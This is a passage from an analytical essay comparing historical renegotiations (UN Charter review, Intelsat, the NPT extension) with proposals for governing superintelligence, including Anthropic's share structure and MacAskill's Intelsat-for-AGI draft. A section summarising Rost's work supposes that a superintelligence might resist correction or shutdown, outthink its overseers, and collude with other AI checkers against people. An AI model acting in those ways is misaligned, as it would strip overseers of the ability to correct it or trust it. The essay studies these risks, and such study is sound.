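On 21 November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed on 16 December by nine votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and France abstaining, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* (1955). A committee of all member states was supposed to choose the date. Sharei recounts that the Assembly renewed the committee's mandate six times between 1957 and 1965. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records the Soviet delegate saying that a review was not justified. The committee recommended only that the Assembly keep the committee going, and the Assembly did so without setting another deadline.

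The conference was never held, though no veto blocked it. The Charter had scheduled only a vote on whether to hold one, and instead of setting a date, the Assembly adopted a phrase that committed nobody to anything. The permanent members lost nothing by waiting, and governments that wanted to limit the veto had little reason to insist on a conference whose results any permanent member could block.

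Interest in using Article 109 has revived recently. In mid-2026 Romania called for it in the General Assembly, according to an article republished by ZNetwork. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, argues that a conference could matter even if amendment is unlikely, because it would give other states a formal place to set out the changes they want. In 1955 the State Department similarly hoped for agreements on procedure that needed no amendment. It is plausible that a conference could help in this way, since UN members have often changed how the Charter works without changing its text. But the permanent members could still ignore whatever they disliked.

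### Intelsat

The best example of a leading power renegotiating and accepting a smaller share is Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers its history.

President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite communications system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. The alternative was probably a private monopoly run by AT&T, the telephone company, which planned a network of medium-altitude satellites serving mainly rich countries. American officials wanted to reach developing countries before communism spread there. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other nations. The government kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations because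 it expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country.

In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. COMSAT managed the system and held 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a matching share of the capital. Later members could receive no more than 17 per cent of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought puts the lowest possible American share at 50.5 per cent. (Taking 17 per cent off 60.1 would leave 49.9, so the original share was probably nearer 61.)

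The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not take the important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision required another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if there was no agreement after sixty days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for ever. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

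The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance in exchange for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and got the geostationary system it wanted. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the Earth, which allows simpler ground stations. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the system covered the world by 1969.

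The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on the permanent terms, and the first conference opened on 24 February 1969. It produced so many competing proposals that a committee spent the year narrowing them down. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and a final conference agreed the text in May 1971. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the country used the system, and gave each government one vote in a new assembly. COMSAT was to hand over management by 1979. Members could also set up regional satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to keep banning.

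The interim terms applied throughout the talks, so the delay helped the United States. The United States probably gave way because it still needed its partners. Other countries had to build or permit the ground stations, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies. The Europeans were also catching up. France and Germany launched a regional satellite in 1974, though on an American rocket, and Europe had its own launcher by 1979.

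### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent from the start. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever while five states kept them. Under the compromise, a conference held twenty-five years after the treaty took effect would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear states had no veto over this decision.

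The treaty took effect in 1970, so the conference met in New York in April 1995. The conference was the non-nuclear states' best opportunity to demand progress on disarmament. Indonesia and some other non-aligned countries wanted to renew the treaty for twenty-five years at a time, which would have given the non-nuclear states the same opportunity in 2020. But more than a hundred countries signed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

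Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The parties still review the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years, but they no longer decide whether it should continue.

Most non-nuclear states had little bargaining power in 1995 because they wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to survive. It stopped their neighbours from getting the bomb, so letting it lapse would have hurt them at least as much as it hurt the nuclear powers. The members made the decision on schedule and chose to remove the treaty's expiry date.

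### What makes a reopening real

| Provision | What the text scheduled | If governments could not agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade clause | End of a ban on legislation, 1808 | The trade lost its constitutional protection | Congress banned imports at once |
| UN Charter, Article 109 | A vote on holding a conference, 1955 | The Charter stayed as it was | No conference |
| Intelsat | Talks on permanent terms, from 1969 | The interim terms continued, but partners could build rival systems | The American vote fell to 40 per cent |
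| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A vote on how long to extend it, 1995 | Unclear, since every option in the text was an extension | The treaty became permanent |

A fixed date helps, because governments can postpone a conference that has none, but it is not enough, since the UN and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both had dates. The rule that applies if nobody reaches agreement matters more. South Carolina needed a new majority to keep the slave trade protected after 1808, but the permanent members of the Security Council could keep their veto by doing nothing. At Intelsat the text favoured the United States, and the pressure to compromise came from what its partners could withhold or build for themselves.

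Bargaining power also has to shift away from whoever benefits from the original rule. It shifted as European technology improved during the 1960s, and it had shifted by 1807 because Virginia's interests had separated from South Carolina's. It did not shift at the United Nations, where the permanent members of the Security Council had the same power over ratification in 1955 as in 1945.

It is hard to get a powerful party to sign a rule that will later hurt it. The United States accepted the Intelsat bargain because it valued the first few years most. South Carolina's delegates may have agreed to let the slave trade's constitutional protection expire in 1808 partly because many southerners expected population growth to give them a majority in the House by then. The great powers at San Francisco had no comparable reason to let their vetoes expire.

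### If the leader no longer needs a deal

Whoever holds decisive power under a temporary arrangement may never agree to renegotiate it. For centuries, Roman dictators held office for up to six months and then gave it up. But Julius Caesar, who had defeated his rivals and commanded the army, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Suppose an interim deal is worth 60 to the leading party, and the others offer it 40 at the renegotiation. If the interim terms continue until everyone agrees, the leader will refuse. If the deal expires and the leader could get only 30 on its own, it will accept. But if it has become strong enough to take 80 on its own, it will refuse either way, and the expiry will free it from the deal's limits. A state or company directing a superintelligence might become that strong before the deal expired. Forethought accepts that if American dominance grew over time, the United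 States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

A party that strong could also break a permanent treaty, so making the rules permanent would not solve the problem. But the weaker parties may have bargaining power at the start that they will lose by waiting. The Europeans could wait in 1964 because they expected to become stronger. Anyone who expects to become weaker should settle the most important protections immediately and make them permanent.

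A better reply is to let the leader's authority expire but keep the limits on the leader, and to renegotiate while the leader still depends on the others. Forethought notes that in AI, the United States relies on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. This gives American allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites, but they could lose it if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips. New talks would therefore have to be scheduled before that happens, and probably well before, since the Intelsat talks took more than two years to produce a text.

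## Where does the comparison with superintelligence fail?

The parties in Philadelphia, San Francisco and the atomic talks were states, so lessons about how they bargained may not apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. When European governments renegotiated Intelsat, they also dealt with a state, the United States, which had created its satellite company by statute. No government created OpenAI or Anthropic.

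### Companies hold the technology

States funded and controlled nuclear technology for its first decades. Zaidi and Dafoe expected in 2021 that private companies would continue to advance AI whatever governments did, and so far they have been right. Chesterman (2025) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models Stanford University counted for 2022. He thinks the division between public and private power may matter more for AI than the one between the United States and China.

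Five governments got vetoes in the UN Charter because a security organisation could not work without the strongest states. A charter for superintelligence might need a few companies just as badly, but international organisations have no seats for companies, so the UN Charter is a weaker guide to who must take part. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, called on member states not to use certain harmful systems but, as Chesterman points out, merely "encourages the private sector" to obey existing law.

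Some companies have written their own founding documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its structure on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, and its trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

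The sale closed in November, so these rules are in force. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three because they control the general shareholder vote. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on general matters. The trustees appoint their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The current trustees are a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is vacant.

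Like the framers of the US Constitution, the people who designed Anthropic's governance divided power between bodies and decided how long each part would last. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Before the sale, the company's charter did not let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. This was much like the rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not tell how else someone might dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side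 with them.

Nobody outside the company ratified this arrangement. Investors accepted it by buying shares and can leave by selling them, but most people a superintelligence would affect will never own shares.

However, a company's charter is valid only under the law of a state, and a legislature can override it. Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which at its height controlled half of world trade and had its own army. The British Parliament began to regulate the company's rule in India in 1773 and took over that rule in 1858, after a rebellion. Governments can therefore recover power from a company, although Britain took 85 years to do so. If the American government took control of the leading AI developers, the comparison with 1946 would be much closer.

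### Can people govern something more capable than they are?

In *Federalist* No. 51 Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". His checks work because a senator is about as clever as a president and can usually tell what the president is trying to do. A superintelligence might outthink everyone assigned to check it. Unlike the uranium that the atomic negotiators sought to control, it might also have aims of its own.

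*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed roughly comparable minds on both sides. This went unstated because it had always been true. To test what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He tries out six tests, each on an existing institution, and then applies them to the system.

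| Test | Question | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow the reasons for its decisions? | An algorithm that advises judges on sentences | People could read its reasoning and still not understand it |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Central banks | Overseers could not judge the explanations or be sure penalties would work |
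| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It might be able to resist |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions, so that it cannot interfere at will? | The European Commission | Its ability gives it the power to interfere, even if it never does |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' review of draft EU laws | It does almost everything better, so its mandate keeps growing |
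| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it fails? | Bank regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system |

Rost classes the failures on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they would persist however people built the system. He thinks better institutions, such as courts that police the system's mandate or several systems that check one another, might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience, but that fixing those on legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory.

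His most important point is that separate safeguards could fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see how fast prices are rising and replace the governor. But if overseers can't evaluate what a superintelligence does, they can't understand its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions.

Rost writes mainly about AI that governs, whereas the founders of an AI regime might have humans make every decision. But he extends the argument to any system whose abilities grow faster than its overseers' tools for interpreting it. People who give orders to a superintelligence also need to know whether it has followed them.

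One objection is that he took his tests from democratic theory, so a superhuman mind was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions had mixed results on the tests, which would not have happened if the tests were rigged. This only partly answers the objection, because those institutions are run by humans and would also have mixed results on tests that only human-like minds could pass.

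Overseers who lacked the ability of the people they oversaw have often relied on rival experts, or on results that are easier to check than to produce. Truman could not have designed a bomb, and it took other physicists to expose the weakness of denaturing. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers and confirm their product, even if they could never have found the primes from the product alone.

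No calculation of that kind will show whether a treaty drafted by a superintelligence will serve a country well for fifty years. Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge the results. Other AI systems could act as the rival experts, but they might share the same faults or find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. So oversight requires at least one check that can keep up with the system and that people have reason to trust, though not every voter or official has to match the system's ability. Nobody has shown how to guarantee such a check.

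Rost's claim that there are four structural failures is weaker than this argument. He admits that the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem if better tools let people understand an AI's reasoning. He also says that accountability can be fixed technically, even though he gives a structural reason why its parts fail together.

### Rules that do not wear out

Entrenched rules have usually eroded because people died, refused to enforce them or rebelled. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could remove these causes, and that an institution with AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

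They first argue that human rulers die and their successors want different things, but computers can copy a detailed statement of goals, or an entire AI system that has them, without loss. A computer might keep three copies of a text, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting any given letter before the next check. If it restores each letter by majority, it can make an error only when at least two copies corrupt the same letter, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in a hundred million.

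Americans still argue about how the framers would have applied the Constitution to situations they never imagined. An institution run by AI could keep copies of its original systems and ask them how the rules apply to a new case. It could also compare its current systems with those copies and replace any that had drifted.

AI systems could then replace soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, as many did when communist governments fell in 1989. Finally, the institution could survive disasters by keeping copies in many places, and survive rivals if it started with most of the world's economic and military power.

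This is a claim about what would be technically possible, not a forecast. It assumes that people can build AGI, that they can make it reliably pursue the goals they choose, and that a dominant power or coalition wants to fix those goals for good. An institution that did so would have to be far more durable than the average constitution, which lasts seventeen years and so has roughly a 6 per cent chance of ending in any year. To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million.

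The weakest assumption is that the AI systems would be reliable. Majority voting among copies works only if they fail independently, and whatever fools one AI system may fool all its identical copies. A system might also have learned goals slightly different from the ones its makers intended, and perfect copying would then lock in goals that nobody chose.

Interpreting the rules might be harder than storing them. Two faithful copies of the original system could give different answers to the same question if someone phrased it differently for each, so whoever wrote the questions would have some power over the rules. And if rival powers each had advanced AI, competition could force them to change their rules, as it has forced states to do.

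One of the main lessons of the older cases is that rigid rules were dangerous partly for the people who wrote them, because opponents eventually replaced the whole document. Even a much weaker version of the argument would undermine that lesson. An institution would escape this danger if nobody could desert or overthrow it for two centuries, whether or not it lasted a million years.

The same reliability could help founders who wanted their rules to change. UN members could postpone their review conference indefinitely, but AI systems enforcing a founding text could end the leader's authority on a fixed date unless the other parties renewed it. This would work only if the leader could not reprogram the systems beforehand.

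### Does an advantage in AI level off?

Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, building more adds little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A lead in AI could also become more valuable as progress speeds up. If two developers' systems double in capability every six months, by some agreed measure, the developer that is six months ahead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If AI then takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes its systems sixty-four times as capable.

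Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. If AI never produces that balance, governments may never reach an equivalent of the 1968 treaty. This mainly weakens the lessons of the later nuclear treaties. The Baruch Plan is less affected, because in 1946 neither side could count on retaliating and Americans expected their advantage to last.

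Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a substitute for the nuclear balance. As Hatz describes it, rival powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it runs on. But a nuclear power retaliates after an attack it can see, while a government using this strategy would have to act on a forecast that its rival was about to pull ahead. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, as the CIA's were before the first Soviet atomic test.

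Nuclear weapons are a better reason to think some balance will survive. A country that falls behind in AI may still have them, and its rival would have to find and disable nearly all of them before it could safely dictate terms. Superintelligence might eventually make that possible, but until then nuclear deterrence would limit what a country could achieve with a lead in AI.

### Ratification takes months

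The US Constitution took nine months from signature to ratification by the ninth state, and the UN Charter took four months from signature to come into force. During an intelligence explosion, the AI systems a text describes might be obsolete before anyone has ratified it. This is a serious problem for founders who want public consent, because ratification was the Philadelphia framers' best defence against the charge that they had staged a coup.

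Starting earlier creates a different problem, which Chesterman takes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

Governments can bring an agreement into effect sooner by applying it before they ratify it, but provisional terms can last for decades. Twenty-three countries negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its first members began applying it provisionally in January 1948. It governed much of world trade on that basis for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

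The Constitution has survived more than two centuries of technological change because most of it sets out who decides and how, rather than rules for particular machines. Rules about who decides are less likely to become obsolete during ratification. But they work only if Congress or a court has time to decide before the next change, which it may not have if AI progress is fast enough.

### Inspection, visible harm and the aftermath of war

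The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants could reasonably propose to take uranium enrichment away from every country, because few industries needed it. But AI runs on chips that also do ordinary commercial work, and people can copy a trained model, unlike a bomb. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged nuclear developments easier to verify than AI developments, since other countries can detect tests and missile deployments from outside.

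Later research makes this difference look smaller. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker that concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a small number of firms control the supply of advanced chips, though chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which shows that a government can control part of this supply. But it did so to stay ahead of a rival, which is very different from letting that rival inspect American data centres.

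Everyone who negotiated over the Baruch Plan knew what had happened at Hiroshima. No AI disaster has been comparable, and the risks remain harder to picture. Rost notes that more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for action against uncontrolled superintelligence, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. These warnings are unlikely to move governments as much as the destruction of a city would. But even Hiroshima did not produce an agreement. By the time a danger is visible, one side may already have a lead it does not want to give up.

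The great powers that negotiated in 1945 and 1946 had also just fought a world war as allies, which gave them a common purpose that governments lack today. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the Americans and Soviets had in 1946. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the dispute over chips have since made relations look more like those of 1946.

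AI has also become more secretive. Zaidi and Dafoe described it as international and largely public, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods. Other developers, especially in China, do publish their models for anyone to run. Even a secret lead might not last long. Toby Ord, whose 2022 study of the atomic bomb project Hatz summarises, points out that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos. He therefore rejects plans to delay safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it.

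### What can an analogy prove?

The choice of precedent often determines much of the conclusion. Chesterman reviews a book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, which compares AI with the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. Britain regulated embryo research by requiring licences and banning experiments after fourteen days. Someone who starts from that example will probably recommend a regulator with clear limits, while someone who starts from the Baruch Plan will worry about vetoes and inspections. Chesterman calls Harding's examples curious for an argument about public participation, since private companies now dominate space travel.

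With only one national constitution, one world charter and one failed plan for atomic control to study, nobody can tell what was typical of such negotiations and what was peculiar to Madison, Stalin or the year 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe respond by paying less attention to the outcome and more to the many smaller decisions along the way. That helps with a claim such as "secrecy kept experts from correcting Groves", which historians can check against letters and minutes.

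Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how leaders use historical comparisons, through the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials used analogies to define the problem, judge the stakes and predict which policies would work, and the Korean War influenced them most. From it they inferred that the United States could rescue the South, but also that invading the North might bring in China, which helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson escalated gradually.

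George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out in 1964 that South Vietnam differed from South Korea, which had had a stable government, a UN mandate and an open invasion to resist. His colleagues kept using the analogy anyway. Khong found that policymakers tend to choose precedents for their surface similarities and hold on to them despite contrary evidence. An official who has already decided that AI is the new atomic bomb may be just as hard to persuade with a list of differences.

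Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, is more favourable to analogies. She argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. It can provide concepts such as deterrence, identify failed approaches to avoid, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Acheson and Lilienthal's plan for international ownership has inspired similar proposals for AI.

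Her selection of works probably helped produce this conclusion. The review left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case closely or made no recommendations for AI, so it would have missed many people who had considered the comparison and rejected it. She also counts it as a lesson when researchers discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, although they learn this mostly from studying AI. Her point about imagination is stronger, because the mere existence of a precedent proves that governments can take an idea seriously.

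### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

Some critics object to the idea of superintelligence itself. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the industry's enthusiasts and those who warn of human extinction both help sustain a picture of AI with supreme abilities. It cites OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which said it was hard to fathom how much good or how much damage human-level AI could do. Both predictions make the company sound important. Talk of founding moments may add to this effect by likening executives to James Madison, and it can draw attention away from what their companies already do to workers or competitors.

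Anthropic's filing provides some evidence for this view. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors who bought shares were therefore paying partly for the prospect of an intelligence explosion. But he also finds that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. If warnings of catastrophe were mainly a sales technique, we would expect the company to emphasize them when selling shares.

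A claim may be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Atomic scientists gained money and influence from the belief that their weapon had changed the world, and that belief was correct. AI companies' forecasts need to be checked by people who don't stand to gain from them, but much of the argument about who should direct AI would remain even if superintelligence never arrived. Anthropic's trust, for example, elects directors who already oversee systems that many people use, and most of those people had no part in choosing the trustees.

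## What do current proposals take from these precedents?

Despite these differences, several people have drafted terms for governing superintelligence. MacAskill borrows most directly from the founding of institutions. He compares one of his proposals to the UN Charter and models another on Intelsat. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence altogether draw more on nuclear arms control.

### A convention during a one-month pause

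MacAskill wants the United States to promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once an intelligence explosion begins, and to host a convention during that month. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the proposal as work in progress and leaves open whether enforcement would work.

A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, using AI test results, investment figures and economic data as guidelines. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, such as limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, rights for digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

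The plan depends on when the panel acts. If it waits too long, one country may be so far ahead that others can no longer influence it by refusing to sell it equipment or by threatening to steal its models or, at the extreme, to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If it acts too soon, political leaders won't believe that an intelligence explosion is near, and delegates will have weaker AI to help them think. MacAskill hopes for a period in between, when leaders can see what is coming but no country yet has such a lead. A declared threshold would also give governments and campaigners a single event to prepare for instead of a gradual change.

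The UN never held its review conference because governments had to choose the date and didn't. MacAskill proposes to avoid this by leaving the date to experts and having the United States commit beforehand to act on their decision. That commitment would still depend on the president at the time honoring it.

MacAskill compares inviting the countries that pause to offering UN membership to those that had opposed the Axis powers. He expects the United States to have the final say, as he thinks it did in 1945, when he says it wrote almost the whole Charter. This exaggerates the American role and leaves out that the other great powers accepted American drafts partly because each got a veto. Under his proposal, foreign delegates could contribute ideas, but they could block anything only by refusing to sign.

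The United States might also ignore the treaties if it expected to hold all the power soon afterwards. MacAskill answers that leaders sometimes keep agreements they could break, and that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as moving later AI development into an international project. He calls writing the rules now the best alternative to his plan, but prefers to wait because delegates would know more by then and have better AI advice, and because a scheduled convention would encourage people to start work early. The convention might equally give politicians an excuse to postpone difficult questions.

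A month is very short for such a convention. The Philadelphia delegates took nearly four months, and the San Francisco conference took two even though the great powers had already agreed on most of the text. MacAskill says that governments could extend the convention and that people usually do most of the work on a constitution before the delegates meet.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill has also designed Intelsat for AGI, an international project to build AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which a system must, among other things, be cheaper than human experts to count as AGI.

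The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval to train any AI system using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later, and leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it.

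Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would share in the profits but could not vote.

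Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals, when to release it and how to amend the treaty. The table assumes that the eight other founders have equal shares and that all shares count as votes.

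| Supporters of a major decision | Votes | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails: too few votes |
| The United States and all the non-founders | 85% | 1 of 9 | Fails: too few founders |
| The same, plus four other founders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Fails: too few founders |
| The same, plus a fifth | 94.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes |
| The nine founders alone | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes, barely |

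The United States could block any major decision alone, because nobody can reach two-thirds without its votes. Treaty amendments count as major decisions, so it could also stop anyone from reducing its share. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision, with only 7.5 per cent of the votes between them. The non-founders together would have 33 per cent, just too little to block anything. MacAskill has in effect recreated the veto of 1945 with one permanent member instead of five, and given the other founders a collective veto like the one that the elected members of the Security Council have.

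The allies' veto is weaker in the draft treaty than in MacAskill's summary of the design. The summary includes a test of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, the allies would lose their veto if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were left out of the count. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. These are probably oversights in a rough draft, but they would matter a great deal in a signed treaty.

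In addition to voting rules, MacAskill proposes safeguards meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

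Lilienthal's consultants wanted a similar balance in 1946 when they proposed spreading atomic plants among rival countries. The American government could disconnect a switch on its own soil, so the divided weights are probably the better protection. But if any one government could use the switches by itself, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than any the voting rules provide.

The treaty is an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's first agreements. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This may be too late for the other members to negotiate better terms. The Europeans got better terms from Intelsat because the United States still needed them, but five years after AGI, the United States might not need anyone. The draft also has no rule for when the members cannot agree. If the interim terms continued, the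 United States would keep its 52 per cent.

It isn't obvious why the United States would join. MacAskill argues that joining would let it share the costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its chip supply while still deciding most things itself. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to supply China instead. He admits that such threats seem far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they feared losing all their power to whoever built AGI first. That may be right, but the same fear would give the United States more reason to keep control.

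China has even less reason to join. It would have too few votes to block anything, but if it stayed out and kept training its own frontier models, it would be shut out of AI-related trade. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer in 1946, partly because it expected the other members to outvote it.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants China to help lead a treaty from the start. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, hopes that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, will agree on a global treaty that prevents superintelligence without creating a worldwide dictatorship. A treaty signed by a hundred other countries would be useless without America and China, so "it is all in the hands of two men". The coalition therefore tries to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including Vice-President JD Vance, Altman and Elon Musk. Its pitch includes the fact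 that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born.

Guerreschi says the coalition will learn from the mistakes of 1946 and use "a more effective treaty-making model". An earlier idea was a constituent assembly modelled on the Philadelphia convention. The framers could proceed without Rhode Island because they required only nine states to ratify, but an AI treaty could hardly proceed without the United States or China.

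The coalition has not read the original plan as carefully as its ambitions require. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about inspection, the veto and who should disarm first, yet *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, an earlier essay on Guerreschi's website, describes the Soviet counter-proposal as "similar" to the American one. A new treaty would have to resolve the same disagreements.

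Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the AI race between the United States and China is closer to a "stag hunt" than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which is why many people doubt that the two countries would ever agree. In the stag hunt, a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could catch a hare alone, and a hunter who doubts the others will settle for that worse meal. On this view, both countries would prefer a shared slowdown and race only because neither trusts the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

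If the race is a stag hunt, a treaty needs reliable inspection more than the swift punishment that Baruch demanded. But a race is a stag hunt only if both governments would rather slow down together than win. Neither the US nor the Soviet government seems to have felt that way about the bomb in 1946, and Trump's dismissal of international guardrails in September suggests that he doesn't feel that way about AI.

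### Treaties to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

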